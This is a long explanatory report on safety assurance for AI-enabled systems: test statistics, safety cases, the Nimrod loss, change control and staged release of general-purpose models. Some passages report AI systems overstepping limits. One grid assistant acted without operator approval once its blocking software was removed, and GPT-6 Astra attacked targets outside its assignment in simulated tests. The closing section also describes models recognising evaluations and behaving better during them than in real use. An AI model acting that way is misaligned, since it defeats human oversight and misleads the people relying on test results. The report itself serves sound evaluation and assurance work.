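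Choosing harder cases distorts the failure rate, but testers can correct for this by weighting, a method called importance sampling. Suppose low sun occurs on 2 percent of real approaches. In 1,000 random simulated approaches, the team would see low sun about 20 times. It makes half the runs low-sun instead, and finds 50 misses in those 500 and one miss in the other 500. The raw miss rate is 5.1 percent. Weighting each group by how often it occurs at sea gives

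0.02 × 50/500 + 0.98 × 1/500 = 0.004

or 0.4 percent, comfortably inside the pass mark.

The answer's accuracy depends on the weights. If low sun really occurs on 10 percent of approaches, the same results give 1.2 percent, and the system fails. The team also needs to know which cases are hard and have a simulator that reproduces them faithfully. Mechanical engineers can often avoid these problems by overloading a part, because a beam that holds ten tonnes will also hold five. Software has no such continuity, as Littlewood and Strigini explain, so a detector that copes with fog might still miss a red kayak in sunshine. They regard stress testing mainly as a way to find faults.

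### The case for a separate protective system

Designers can also reduce how much they have to prove about the AI. In *Design for Validation*, Johnson and Butler argue for designing a system so that its reliability does not depend directly on quantities nobody can measure. One way is to add a simple protective system that takes over when the complicated one fails.

In a workshop talk, Strigini (2025) gave a calculation that shows why a second line of defence is so valuable. Suppose an assessor is 90 percent sure that the chance of a mishap is one in 10 million per mission, and thinks it could be one in 100 if she is wrong. Her overall estimate is about one in 1,000, and nearly all of it comes from the 10 percent chance that she is wrong. Improving the main claim to one in a billion would hardly change the estimate. But if she can show that the chance of a mishap is no more than one in 10,000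 even when the main claim is wrong, the estimate falls to about one in 100,000. A protective system can support that kind of backup claim.

Suppose the owner of the plant with a learned controller on its steam valve will accept one dangerous overheating per million hours. Without a shutdown system, showing that the controller meets this limit would take 3 million hours with no overheating, or 342 years on one reactor. If the owner adds a conventional shutdown system that fails on no more than one demand in 100, the controller may start to overheat the reactor once per 10,000 hours, because the shutdown system will stop 99 of every 100 such events. Showing that the controller meets this looser limit takes about 30,000 hours with no such event, which is 3.4 years on one reactor or four months on ten identical ones. Engineers can test the shutdown system separately with 299 simulated temperature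 rises, and can also read its logic.

Multiplying the two figures is valid only if the shutdown is no more likely to fail when the controller does. If both use the same temperature sensor and a faulty reading causes one in 100 of the controller's failures, the shutdown will miss about two in 100 instead of one, and the accident rate doubles. For the same reason, a second learned component is usually poor protection. Littlewood and Strigini note that an input that is hard for one version of a program tends to be hard for another. Two detectors trained on similar images may well miss the same grey kayak.

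On the invented ship, the officer is the second line of defence. The accident rate is the product of three figures: one kayak on a collision course every 200 hours, one miss in 100 approaches, and one officer in ten who fails to react in time. The team can test each figure even though it cannot test the product. Testing the miss rate takes the 299 dummy approaches. Testing the officers takes 29 unannounced failures in a bridge simulator, and they must catch every one in time.

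The first figure is the weakest. Stages 1 and 3 total 560 hours, and if the ship meets three kayaks on a collision course in that time, the team can claim only that the ship meets fewer than one every 72 hours. The combined claim is then one dangerous failure in 72,000 hours, which is outside the SIL 1 range. Counting kayaks from the shore for a summer would improve the first figure cheaply. With each figure at 95 percent confidence, the team can be at least 85 percent confident that all three hold. To check that the officer and the camera do not fail together, the team should build the simulator test from the approaches that the camera missed.

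## The safety case, the release decision and approval after changes

After the trials, someone has to decide whether the invented ship may carry cargo with the system steering. The test results alone can't settle this, because 299 approaches without a miss are evidence about the detector, and the flag state needs to know whether the whole ship is safe enough on a public coast. In many high-risk industries, the builder connects test results to the safety of the whole system with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use.

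### A safety case for the invented ship

A safety case starts with a claim and the limits within which it holds. Test results, analyses and records provide the evidence, and an argument explains why that evidence supports the claim. The builder also lists what it has assumed without proof and any remaining doubts.

If the shore count, the 299 dummy approaches and the 29 simulator tests of officers all give the results the team needs, the safety case for the kayak hazard could fit into one table.

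| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | In daylight, at 10 knots, with two nautical miles of visibility, sea state 3 or less and an officer on lookout, the ship fails to avoid a kayak no more than once in 200,000 hours |
| Argument | A dangerous failure needs a kayak on a collision course (once in 200 hours), a miss by the system (one in 100) and an officer who reacts too late (one in ten) |
| Evidence | The shore count, the 299 approaches and the 29 simulator tests |
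| Assumptions | Dummy kayaks look like real ones to the cameras, the officer is no more likely to fail when the cameras do, and the ship runs the software version that the team tested |
| Open doubts | Nobody has tested paddleboards or swimmers, few approaches were into low sun, and the team is only 85 percent confident that all three figures hold |

An assessor can challenge each part of the safety case separately. She might accept all the evidence but reject the assumption that the officer and the cameras fail independently, since low sun could dazzle both. If she had only test reports, she would have to find that assumption herself.

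A real ship needs a similar argument for every serious hazard. Engineers often draw these arguments as diagrams in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which links boxes for claims to boxes for evidence. Before final approval, IMO asks for a summary of why the design is equivalent to what existing rules require and how the applicant demonstrated compliance. This summary contains much of what a safety case would, though IMO does not require one by name. Molloy suggests safety cases, which aerospace already uses, as one way to satisfy goal-based rules of this kind.

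### AMLAS, a method for learned components

The table's half-line on the learned component leaves out most of the work involved. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out a University of York method for building that part of the safety case. The method has six stages, each of which ends with a written argument. A team that finds a problem in a late stage goes back to an earlier one.

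1. *Scoping.* The team decides which of the system's safety requirements the learned component has to meet. If a person or a conventional sensor would catch some of its errors, the component carries less of the burden. On the ship, the officer's lookout enters the argument here.
2. *Safety requirements.* The team translates each requirement into something it can measure in the model's output. For a car, "identify pedestrians at the crossing" might become a rule that the box drawn around a pedestrian is at most 10 percent larger than necessary. The requirements must cover performance and also robustness, meaning how well the model copes with inputs somewhat different from its training data.
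3. *Data.* The team specifies what the data must contain and collects three separate sets, one for building the model, one for the developers' own tests and one for verification. It logs its decisions on the way.
4. *Model learning.* The developers train several candidate models, test them, choose one and record why.
5. *Verification.* The team tests the chosen model on the verification data, which must not have influenced the training in any way. Mathematical proof can supplement this where it is possible.
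6. *Deployment.* Engineers put the model into the complete system and test it in the conditions where it will work.

The third stage gets the most detailed advice. Data have to be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, and a dataset that looks impressive can fail on any of these. In one example from Hawkins and colleagues, 93.6 percent of the training data for a DeepMind model that detects acute kidney failure came from men, although doctors would use it on women too. Labels can also be wrong. In a study of retinal images, the same model's errors fell by 30 percent when three specialists resolved their disagreements over the labels instead of taking a majority vote. The ship's builder could have the same problem if two labellers call a grey smudge a wave and a third calls it a kayak.

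Completeness is harder because the combinations multiply. A detector for 43 road signs at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and with eight degrees of obstruction has 16,856 combinations to cover. Hawkins and colleagues accept that most practical systems will have gaps, and want the team to identify the gaps and explain why they do not matter.

The people who collect verification data should try to find cases where the model fails, and the model's developers should know nothing about that data. The Pentagon hides its independent test set from developers for the same reason.

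AMLAS covers only the learned component, mainly one trained on labelled examples before it enters service. It assumes that the system's safety requirements are correct and records that assumption. If the ship's team never thought of swimmers, it could complete all six stages correctly without testing how the component handles them.

Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, applied the whole AMLAS method to a system that brakes a car automatically for pedestrians. They believed this was the first comprehensive use of AMLAS by people who had not written it. Although they deliberately chose a very limited set of driving conditions, the safety case was still large, with 34 items of evidence. They published all of it, which is rare and lets outsiders look for flaws.

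Two of their lessons apply directly to the ship. First, simulator images were a weak source of negative examples (things that are not pedestrians), presumably because a simulator contains only the clutter that somebody programmed into it. A sea simulator would have the same problem with driftwood and seabirds. Second, the whole team has to agree on the formula that ranks candidate models, because setting how many false alarms are worth one extra detection is a safety decision. Borg and colleagues conclude that they had enough evidence for the learned component. However, their car exists only in a simulator, so the project shows that people can carry out the method but not whether it prevents accidents.

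### A broader claim for defence systems

Weapons buyers want to know both whether a system is safe and whether it works. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes a wider top claim for US defence: the system will achieve its purpose without unacceptable risk, within its defined scope and throughout its life.

They want one argument to combine reviews that different offices now conduct separately. A security team may look for familiar software weaknesses while a safety board checks a robot's mechanical parts. Both may approve the robot without either asking whether a doctored image could make it move dangerously.

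The process has three phases. In the first, the developers describe the system, break the top claim into smaller ones, and agree what evidence each needs and how people will review and accept it. In the second, they test, fix and retest until the responsible people accept the case. In the third, which lasts as long as the system is in use, they monitor it, control changes, and reassess it at regular intervals, after major changes and whenever an unexpected risk appears. A system can therefore lose its assurance even if nobody changes it, for example if the enemy adopts new camouflage.

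Kapusta and colleagues' proposal sets no acceptable level of risk or performance and assigns no roles, and they say that programmes would need more detail to apply it. The second phase also has no step for cancelling a system. Developers continue until the system is accepted, even though the process is supposed to allow for rejection.

### Three ways to decide that a risk is acceptable

IMO's benchmark, which has no equivalent in the American proposal, is that an autonomous ship should be as safe as people expect a conventional ship to be. This is easy to defend in public because people already accept conventional ships. It is harder to measure, since few owners know how often an ordinary crew fails to see a small craft such as a kayak. The Code's definitions don't help much either, because they describe an intolerable risk as one that is neither negligible nor tolerable.

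British safety law generally requires risk to be as low as reasonably practicable, or ALARP. The owner of a risk must keep reducing it until the money, time or trouble needed for the next improvement would be grossly disproportionate to the safety gained. Some risks are too high to accept, however difficult they are to reduce.

American defence programmes use the standard MIL-STD-882E, which grades each hazard by how likely it is to cause harm and how severe that harm could be. A named official then has to accept the remaining risk before people are exposed to it, and only a more senior official can accept a higher risk.

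A system can pass one rule and fail another on the same evidence. If the invented ship fails to avoid a kayak once in 200,000 hours, and tests of ordinary crews suggest that a conventional ship fails once in 150,000 hours, the invented ship passes IMO's rule.

Suppose a second thermal camera would cost £20,000 and halve the system's misses. The ship sails 3,000 hours a year for 20 years, or 60,000 hours, so the builder should expect 0.3 dangerous failures over its life. If one in three kills the kayaker, that is 0.1 expected deaths, and the camera would prevent 0.05 of them. British government departments value preventing a death at roughly £2 million, which makes the camera worth about £100,000. That is five times its cost, so the builder has to fit it. Without it, the ship fails the British rule even though it is safer than a conventional one.

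The opposite result is also possible. If conventional ships failed only once in 500,000 hours, the invented ship would fail more often than they do, even with the extra camera, which brings it to one failure in 400,000 hours. But if every further improvement cost millions, the builder could argue that the risk was as low as reasonably practicable. A sharp assessor would reply that leaving the system switched off is also a practicable way to reduce the risk and costs very little.

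If the US Navy owned the ship, a one in ten chance of a death over its life would count as a high risk. A senior official could sign to accept the risk with or without the camera, or refuse both options. The signature shows who is responsible, and having to sign may lead the official to ask better questions. But the official gets the ship without bearing the kayaker's risk, so this rule protects outsiders only as well as the official does. For a vessel on a public coast, the British rule seems the best of the three, with IMO's comparison as a minimum.

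### The Nimrod safety case

All these rules depend on an honest account of the risk. The best-known failure to give one involved an aircraft with no AI, the Royal Air Force Nimrod XV230. On 2 September 2006 it caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe in a part of the fuselage with no automatic fire suppression. The inquiry's report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), examined how the aircraft had come to be judged safe in its safety case.

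The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence team drew up the Nimrod's safety case, with the company QinetiQ as independent adviser, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000. The inquiry, quoted in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, found that a widespread belief that the aircraft was "safe anyway", because it had flown for 30 years, had fatally undermined the process. The people who drew up the safety case treated it as paperwork to confirm what everyone already believed.

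Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, gave a speech to nuclear engineers titled *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017). He said that 40 percent of the risks in the safety case had not been closed off or properly reduced, including the fatal one. Nobody who flew or maintained the aircraft at its home base had helped to write the safety case, and very few knew that it existed. The officials signed it off during a slide presentation.

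The 30 years of flying were also weaker evidence than they seemed. The fleet had fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s, and people had come to regard the leaks as normal. The air force kept postponing the retirement of its ageing aircraft and was using them more heavily in Kosovo, Iraq and Afghanistan, so the old record came from younger aircraft doing less demanding work.

Haddon-Cave considered the Nimrod safety case typical of military safety cases. Many were too long and obscure, and gave trivial hazards as much space as catastrophic ones. Auditors checked whether people had followed the process, but seldom whether the aircraft was safe. Years earlier, a public inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove train crash had heard similar complaints about railway safety cases. Haddon-Cave also distrusted GSN diagrams, some of them yards long, because the top box asserts that the system is safe, everybody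 works to support that claim, and the size of the diagram then reassures people.

The builder of the hypothetical ship could easily repeat this mistake. Engineers who have watched 299 approaches without a problem will not want to write a convincing account of how the 300th could kill somebody.

### Doubts, challenge and withdrawal

Haddon-Cave still calls safety cases invaluable, but he wanted to reform them. He proposed renaming them "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming safety, and he wanted them to be short, readable and written in-house with the people who operate the equipment. He said in an earlier speech that the government had accepted almost all of his 84 recommendations (Judiciary of England and Wales, *“Piper 25” Oil & Gas UK Conference*).

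He also drew on two York academics, John McDermid and Tim Kelly, who advise developers to argue that they have controlled the risks and to mark where more work is needed. The row of open doubts in the ship's table marks that remaining work. Each doubt should have an owner and a date, or everybody will end up ignoring it.

Independent review is not enough on its own, since the Nimrod had an independent adviser and its safety case still failed. Kelly observes that a safety case needs one person who can build the argument and another who can attack it, and that the second skill is often missing. The flag state could require the ship's assessor to write a page giving the best case against release, with the builder's answer beside it. This would also reconcile Haddon-Cave's wish for safety cases written in-house with the need for outsiders. The operators should help write the case because they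 know the equipment, while someone else looks for its flaws.

The builder can also say in advance what would make it withdraw its claim. On the ship, this means watching the figures in the argument:

- If the lookout's log shows 11 or more kayaks on a collision course in 1,000 hours, the crew takes over the steering. The argument predicts five, and chance alone would produce 11 or more only about once in 70 such periods. At twice the predicted rate, the ship would be at the very edge of the SIL 1 range.
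- If the system misses a second kayak within a year, the crew also takes over. The argument predicts 0.15 misses a year, so two would be about a one in 100 coincidence.

Conditions like these would have suited the Nimrod aircraft. For example, somebody could have written in 2005 that the fleet must stop flying if fuel leaked near a hot pipe again.

### Do safety cases prevent accidents?

There is little direct evidence that safety cases prevent accidents. The Nimrod inquiry, as quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, found that a competent safety case would have revealed the fire risk and avoided the loss. This is a careful judgement, but it was made with hindsight and covers only one aircraft. The inquiry also shows that a bad safety case can do harm by making people stop worrying.

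Accident statistics are hard to interpret as well. Britain began requiring safety cases for offshore oil and gas installations in the 1990s, after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people. But it also moved offshore safety to a different regulator, and companies changed their equipment and working practices, so any later fall in accidents could have several causes.

A modest experiment could test whether safety cases help assessors find faults. Researchers could plant faults in a system, give all the assessors the same test reports but only half of them a safety case, and count the faults each group finds. Until such experiments produce good results, the reasonable argument for safety cases is that they make assumptions visible, which helps only if someone checks them.

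### Release with limits

The flag state can approve the system with limits. McDermid and Kelly note that authorities normally release systems this way, and limits are often the best response to an unresolved doubt. If the ship's team has little evidence of how the system performs in low sun, the flag state can forbid it to steer towards the sun in the last two hours before sunset. The owner loses a few hours of use a day and can regain them by testing the system in those conditions.

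IMO provides a place for these limits in a record permanently attached to the ship's certificate. The record has spaces for environmental, geographical and operational limitations, and for each fallback state and the conditions for entering it. A port inspector or a new captain can therefore read them without searching the builder's files. The conditions have to be settled during approval and communicated to the people concerned.

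A crew may still break a written limit when its cargo is late. Software can enforce some limits, for instance by blocking automatic steering when the visibility sensor reads less than two miles. Others depend on people, such as the rule that the officer keeps a lookout. Where possible, the flag state should choose limits that software can enforce, and it should set an end date for the whole release. The Nimrod's retirement was repeatedly postponed, which is a warning against moving limits whenever they become inconvenient. If the approval expires after a year, the owner has to present the year's log and apply again.

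### When something changes

An approval covers the ship as the authority examined it, so IMO provides for additional surveys after major repairs or modifications. These may include software updates that could affect the compatibility, security or stability of any software system, changes to the concept of operations, repairs after serious failures, and changes to the list of onshore control centres. The owner should also re-evaluate the concept of operations after any change to hardware, software, operations or management. If the concept changes, the owner repeats the affected part of the risk assessment, and the flag state may decide how much work is required.

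Suppose the owner adds a stop near a popular beach. The software is identical, so the results of the 299 approaches still apply, but the shore count doesn't because it came from a quieter coast. If the ship now meets a kayak on a collision course every 50 hours, the dangerous failure rate rises to one in 50,000 hours, and the owner needs a better detector, a slower speed or a different route.

These rules are harder to apply to a retrained detector. The new version may have the same size, connections and security as the old one, and never crash, yet differ in which kayaks it can detect. An owner could then argue that compatibility, security and stability are unaffected and the concept of operations is unchanged. IMO's list is not exhaustive, and under its software chapter systems should be tested throughout their life, so a flag state could reject this argument. It would be simpler to write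 into the certificate that any change to the trained parameters counts as a modification.

Chemical plants follow a stricter practice called management of change. In 1974 workers at a plant in Flixborough, England, bypassed a cracked reactor with a temporary pipe that no qualified engineer had properly designed. The pipe broke, and the resulting explosion killed 28 people. American process safety rules now require plants to have a written procedure for changes to their chemicals, technology, equipment or operating methods. Before making a change, staff must consider its technical basis, its effect on safety, how long it will last and who must authorise it. They must also train the people affected and update the documents.

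The main exception to approval after a change is a replacement in kind, a part that meets the same design specification, such as an identical valve. A plant manager should treat every retrained model as a change, even a detector that seems to qualify as a replacement in kind because it takes the same images and has the same pass mark. The specification of a learned component is incomplete, so meeting it proves very little.

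A plant reviews nearly every change, but mostly with its own staff, who want to restart production. In shipping, an outside surveyor reviews changes, but only those that somebody has recognised as major. A ship's owner could combine the two approaches by reviewing every change internally and sending the flag state a list of the changes, including those the owner considered too small for a survey.

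Kapusta and colleagues likewise treat retraining as a modification that needs a request, a review and a check that every copy of the system runs the right version. The version check is easy to overlook, but without it an owner with three ships could be running three different versions of the detector under one safety case.

### Retraining the ship's detector

After a few months in service, the hypothetical ship's system has missed some paddleboards, a risk the safety case had listed as an open doubt. The builder adds thousands of paddleboard pictures to the training data and retrains the detector. It then runs the old and new versions on the same 1,000 recorded approaches to small craft.

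| Type of approach | Number | Old version detects | New version detects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kayaks, ordinary conditions | 600 | 596 | 597 |
| Grey kayaks, low sun | 50 | 49 | 42 |
| Paddleboards | 200 | 150 | 190 |
| Other small boats | 150 | 147 | 148 |
| All | 1,000 | 942 | 977 |

The new version is better overall, detecting 97.7 percent instead of 94.2 percent, but it is much worse at grey kayaks in low sun, missing eight instead of one. Training rewards a lower total error, so getting 40 more paddleboards right while missing seven more grey kayaks counts as an improvement. Nothing in the training reflects the fact that missing those extra kayaks is unacceptable. Hawkins and colleagues warn that relying too heavily on a single measure can produce a system that meets its acceptance criteria and still behaves in unintended ways.

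The team should check whether the seven extra misses could be due to chance. If the old version's one miss is also among the new version's eight, seven recordings changed from detected to missed and none changed from missed to detected. If the two versions were equally good, all seven changes would be for the worse only once in 128 times. That is fairly strong evidence when there are four categories. With 100 categories, the team would expect to find an alarming result in one of them by chance, and should test that category again on new recordings.

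If 5 percent of the kayaks on the ship's route are grey ones in low sun, the old version misses about 0.7 percent of all kayaks and the new version about 1.3 percent, so the new version no longer meets the pass mark of at most one miss in 100.

The builder does not have to start again from nothing. The evidence divides roughly like this:

| Evidence | After retraining |
|---|---|
| Shore count of kayaks, turning and stopping distances | Still valid, because the detector does not affect them |
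| Hazard analysis and concept of operations | Review them, and keep them if nothing relevant has changed |
| Emergency stop and hardware fault tests | Mostly valid, but repeat the timing tests in case the new version is slower |
| Simulated encounters | Repeat them with the new version's pattern of misses and false alarms |
| Tests on recorded data | Repeat all of them, report each type of craft separately, and add recordings that the developers have not seen |
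| The 299 dummy approaches | They describe the old version, so the claim of one miss in 100 needs new approaches |
| The 29 simulator tests of officers | Repeat them if the new version fails in different situations |

Conservative Bayesian inference, described earlier, could have reduced the number of new approaches if the assessor had been nearly certain that the new version was no worse. But the table of results gives her a specific reason to believe that it is worse in one respect, so it makes sense to begin the new approaches with a grey dummy at sunset.

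The builder has several options. It can add grey kayaks to the training data and retrain, or keep the old version and move the route away from the paddleboards. It could also run both versions at once and turn for anything that either reports. This would catch everything that either version catches, but it would also include the false alarms of both, and the combination would be a new system that needs its own testing. Whatever the builder chooses, it should run the new version in shadow mode while the approved one steers. It should also keep the old version on board so that the crew can return to software whose test evidence is still valid.

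A builder who retrains the system every month would replace each version before it had finished its 75 days of dummy approaches. The builder can instead release improvements together twice a year, or agree with the flag state beforehand which tests each kind of change requires. If a fault is too dangerous to leave in use that long, the officer can steer the ship by hand until the new version has passed its tests.

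## What transfers to general-purpose AI models

The detector on the invented cargo ship does one job, so its builder can list the conditions it works in and count its misses. A general-purpose model might be used to explain a pressure alarm and also to draft a wedding speech. Much of the industrial testing process still works when one organisation gives such a model one job in a plant, on a ship or in a command centre. It works less well for the company that makes the model and releases it to the public.

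### Advising control-room operators

When a pump or a power line fails, dozens of alarms can sound within a minute, and the operators have to work out which fault caused them. Several research groups want a language model to read the alarms and suggest what to do. NREL, a US national laboratory, called its report the first research effort to use large language models for decisions in a power-grid control room.

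Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026), in *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, tested an assistant of this kind on a computer model of the Greek transmission grid. The language model chooses which analysis to run and explains the result. Ordinary software does the calculations and blocks any action with side effects until an operator approves it. In 590 runs of a 118-task benchmark, the main language model picked the right tool 96.5 percent of the time and completed the task 93.7 percent of the time.

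It therefore failed about one task in 16, but the software's rules held in all 1,416 runs of a second test with four different language models. When the researchers removed that software, the same model acted without approval in all 45 runs that required approval. An owner who bought this system should trust the rules more than the model, because engineers can read the rules and check them separately.

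*Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* (Hwang, Lee and Alam, 2026) tested Gemma 4, an open-weight model (anyone can download its parameters), on a nuclear licensing exam written for people. The test used 14 past exam papers on engineering fundamentals, with 697 questions in total, and applied the human pass mark of 80 percent to each paper. Gemma 4 answered 52 percent of the questions correctly and passed none of the papers. After further training on about 3,600 other exam questions, and with handbook passages to consult, it passed eight.

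Its overall score was then 79.77 percent, just below the pass mark, so a seller who quoted only one of the eight passes would overstate its performance. The score may also be slightly too high, because some exam questions were modified versions of questions in the training set. Human candidates who passed this paper still had to pass a second exam about their own plant and an operating test, so Hwang and colleagues limit their claim to general knowledge.

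A better way to test an AI adviser is to put operators through simulated emergencies with and without it. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) describes a similar experiment in a simulated formaldehyde plant. Its 92 participants, mostly chemical engineering students, formed four groups of 23, one of which had an AI system to support its decisions. With groups of that size, only large benefits can be detected reliably. Suppose 70 percent of operators handle an emergency correctly alone and 85 percent do so with help. If each operator faces one emergency, a comparison of two groups of 23 has about a one in four chance of showing a statistically significant difference.

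In a US Air Force command-centre trial called DASH 3, people and AI systems both drew up plans for military operations. According to Nellis Air Force Base, people took about 19 minutes and 48 percent of their plans were viable. AI systems produced plans in under a minute, and 97 percent of the best system's plans were viable. The viability figures compare the best of several systems with people in general, which favours AI. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that the team observed no hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reported hallucinations in an earlier round.

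Even if 97 percent of the plans are viable, someone still has to check them. If the best system produces one plan a minute for 19 minutes, there is a 44 percent chance that at least one plan is not viable. The comparison should also include the time an officer needs to find it.

### Who can define the use

Suppose the owner of the invented chemical plant, which has a learned controller on its steam valve, adds a language model to advise the operators. The owner can write an ordinary concept of operations stating that the model advises trained operators about alarms on one reactor, receives only that reactor's data and manuals, and cannot move the valve. A HAZOP team can then ask what happens if the model's advice is missing, late or wrong.

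The owner can also set a limit on how often the model gives wrong advice. Suppose the reactor has 50 alarm episodes a year and the model makes a harmful suggestion in one of every 20. Operators spot nine out of ten harmful suggestions, and the rest would overheat the reactor unless the emergency shutdown worked. The shutdown fails on one demand in 100, as before. Harmful advice would then cause a dangerous overheating about once in 400 years, or 3.5 million hours, which is within the owner's limit of one per million hours.

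If the operators come to trust the model and spot only half of its harmful suggestions, the interval falls to 80 years, or about 700,000 hours, and the plant exceeds the limit. The owner therefore has to test both the model and the operators. By the earlier formula, 59 replayed emergencies without a harmful suggestion would support the figure of one in 20 for the model. Testers can measure how often operators spot bad advice by planting it in a simulator without warning them.

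The owner could also screen the advice before an operator sees it. *OperAItor* (2026) describes using a second language model to judge actions that a language model proposes for a chemical process. This avoids the need for a process simulator, but the second model may have been trained on much the same text as the first and make the same mistakes. A plant that already has an accurate simulator should use it to predict the action's effects.

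The model's maker cannot do most of this work. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, divide traditional safety engineering into eight steps:

1. Describe the environment in which the system will work.
2. State what the system has to do.
3. Analyse the hazards.
4. Write safety requirements.
5. Check that those requirements deal with all the hazards.
6. Specify how the system will work.
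7. Build the system and verify it.
8. Make the overall safety case.

Makers of general-purpose models struggle with the first five steps because they do not know where people will use their models. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that the developers of each application have to do these steps. Steps 6 and 7 are difficult for everyone, as they are with any learned component.

The US aviation authority certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, but never software by itself. Software should still be of good general quality, just as the metal in an aircraft part should be. The maker of an AI model is in a similar position to the metal's supplier. The maker can report how often the model makes certain errors, but it cannot promise that a reactor using the model will be safe.

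The plant owner would also benefit from a promise that the model will stay the same for a fixed period, since a new version could invalidate the results from the 59 emergencies. An open-weight model makes this easier because the owner can keep a copy. The system that Hwang and colleagues built runs on one workstation with no network connection. *Control Room of the Future* (Choi, 2026) also describes an alarm tool for grid control rooms that uses an on-site AI model.

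Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, also places the main responsibility on the organisation that uses the AI. Its *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) reports on discussions with nuclear companies about two proposed uses of computer vision. ONR found no fundamental reason why either would be incompatible with existing rules. It expects a plant's operator to control the risks throughout the plant's life, and says that extra protection may be appropriate during early operation. Both proposed systems were narrow, and ONR found few examples of any AI in use at nuclear installations, especially in safety-related functions. A general-purpose adviser would probably need a stronger safety argument than either.

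### Staged release

AI companies already release some models in stages. On 1 September 2026 OpenAI said its model GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical, the highest level of cyber capability in the company's safety framework. Two days later OpenAI began giving access to a limited set of organisations. In its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), it said that paying ChatGPT users and other customers would follow "over the coming days". The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI reserves the full cyber capabilities for a small group of testers.

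OpenAI limited who could use the model and what it would do for them. These limits resemble the permitted exposure in a sea trial, but the second has no close equivalent in the example of the hypothetical ship, because a kayaker encounters the same ship whoever is on the bridge.

The stages were short, though. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first customers send 100,000 requests a day for five days and nothing serious goes wrong. The formula for failure-free tests would then support a rate of less than one serious failure in about 167,000 requests. If the public then sends a billion requests a week, that rate would still allow about 6,000 serious failures a week. The public will also ask different questions from the first customers, so the actual number could be higher.

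A company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it from all users within minutes, whereas a shipowner has to bring every ship into port. The maker of an open-weight model can't withdraw it this way, because other people hold copies. A plant owner's private copy protects the plant against unexpected changes, but it also stays in use if the maker discovers a serious fault. Makers therefore need stronger evidence before they release a model's weights, and owners should register their copies so that the maker can warn them.

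Some companies have written down when they would stop developing or deploying a model. An early edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that their policies set conditions for halting both if the company's safeguards were insufficient. These conditions work like the stop rules of a sea trial, except that the company usually writes them, applies them and can change them. They can still affect releases. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

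### Outside evaluators

Outsiders already watch, repeat and judge tests of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, but they can rarely block a release. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested it with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. In full simulation, the model attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

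AISI needed special access to get these results, because an evaluator with only the public version would have been testing the safeguards along with the model. Its findings appeared on 28 September, 25 days after the rollout began. Customers who started using Astra before then could not take the findings into account, and Britain has no frontier AI law that would have let AISI delay the release.

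Evaluators can also run out of suitable tests. METR, a non-profit, estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), it calls its measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The strongest model it had measured by then had reached that limit. These estimates are also of little use for judging rare failures, because they are based on a 50% success rate.

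In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and the company committed to giving outside evaluators closer access by having them work inside the company. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged to match the commitment. On 29 September, both companies and four others signed a voluntary accord at the White House that covers internal controls and an external auditor but is not enforceable in court.

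An embedded evaluator could see abandoned test runs and question engineers while they still remember the details, as a good assessor of the hypothetical ship would. But the evaluator could come to depend on the company for information, office space and perhaps pay, much like the Boeing employees who represented the aviation authority. The contract should therefore give the evaluator the same protection against dismissal and the same right to publish as the ship's assessor. It should also list the tests the company must hand over.

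Illinois SB 315 instead puts audits into legislation. A legal duty would be harder to drop than a promise when money or time runs short. But an auditor who checks only whether a company followed its own safety plan could give a good report to a company with a bad plan. Haddon-Cave found this weakness in audits of military safety cases.

### When a model recognises a test

Some complicated machines behave differently when they are being tested. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise a laboratory emissions test and pollute less during it. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, but a language model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it to. Its training data may include published tests, and test questions are often tidier or more contrived than real ones.

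Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) examined this ability in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*. They showed models 1,000 prompts and conversation transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one test and one real example, the best model would have rated the test as more test-like about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for people. Models have become more capable since then, so the 83 percent figure may understate how well they recognise tests today. A model that recognises a test won't necessarily behave differently in it, so testers have to measure recognition and changes in behaviour separately.

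If a model does behave differently, the effect on the results can be large. Suppose the plant's adviser makes a harmful suggestion in one of 100 emergencies when it recognises a test, and in one of ten when it does not. If it recognises 80 percent of tests, the measured rate will be

0.8 × 1/100 + 0.2 × 1/10 = 0.028

or 2.8 percent, while the rate in real emergencies will be 10 percent. Running ten times as many tests would only measure the wrong figure more precisely, because the model itself breaks the assumption that test conditions match real use.

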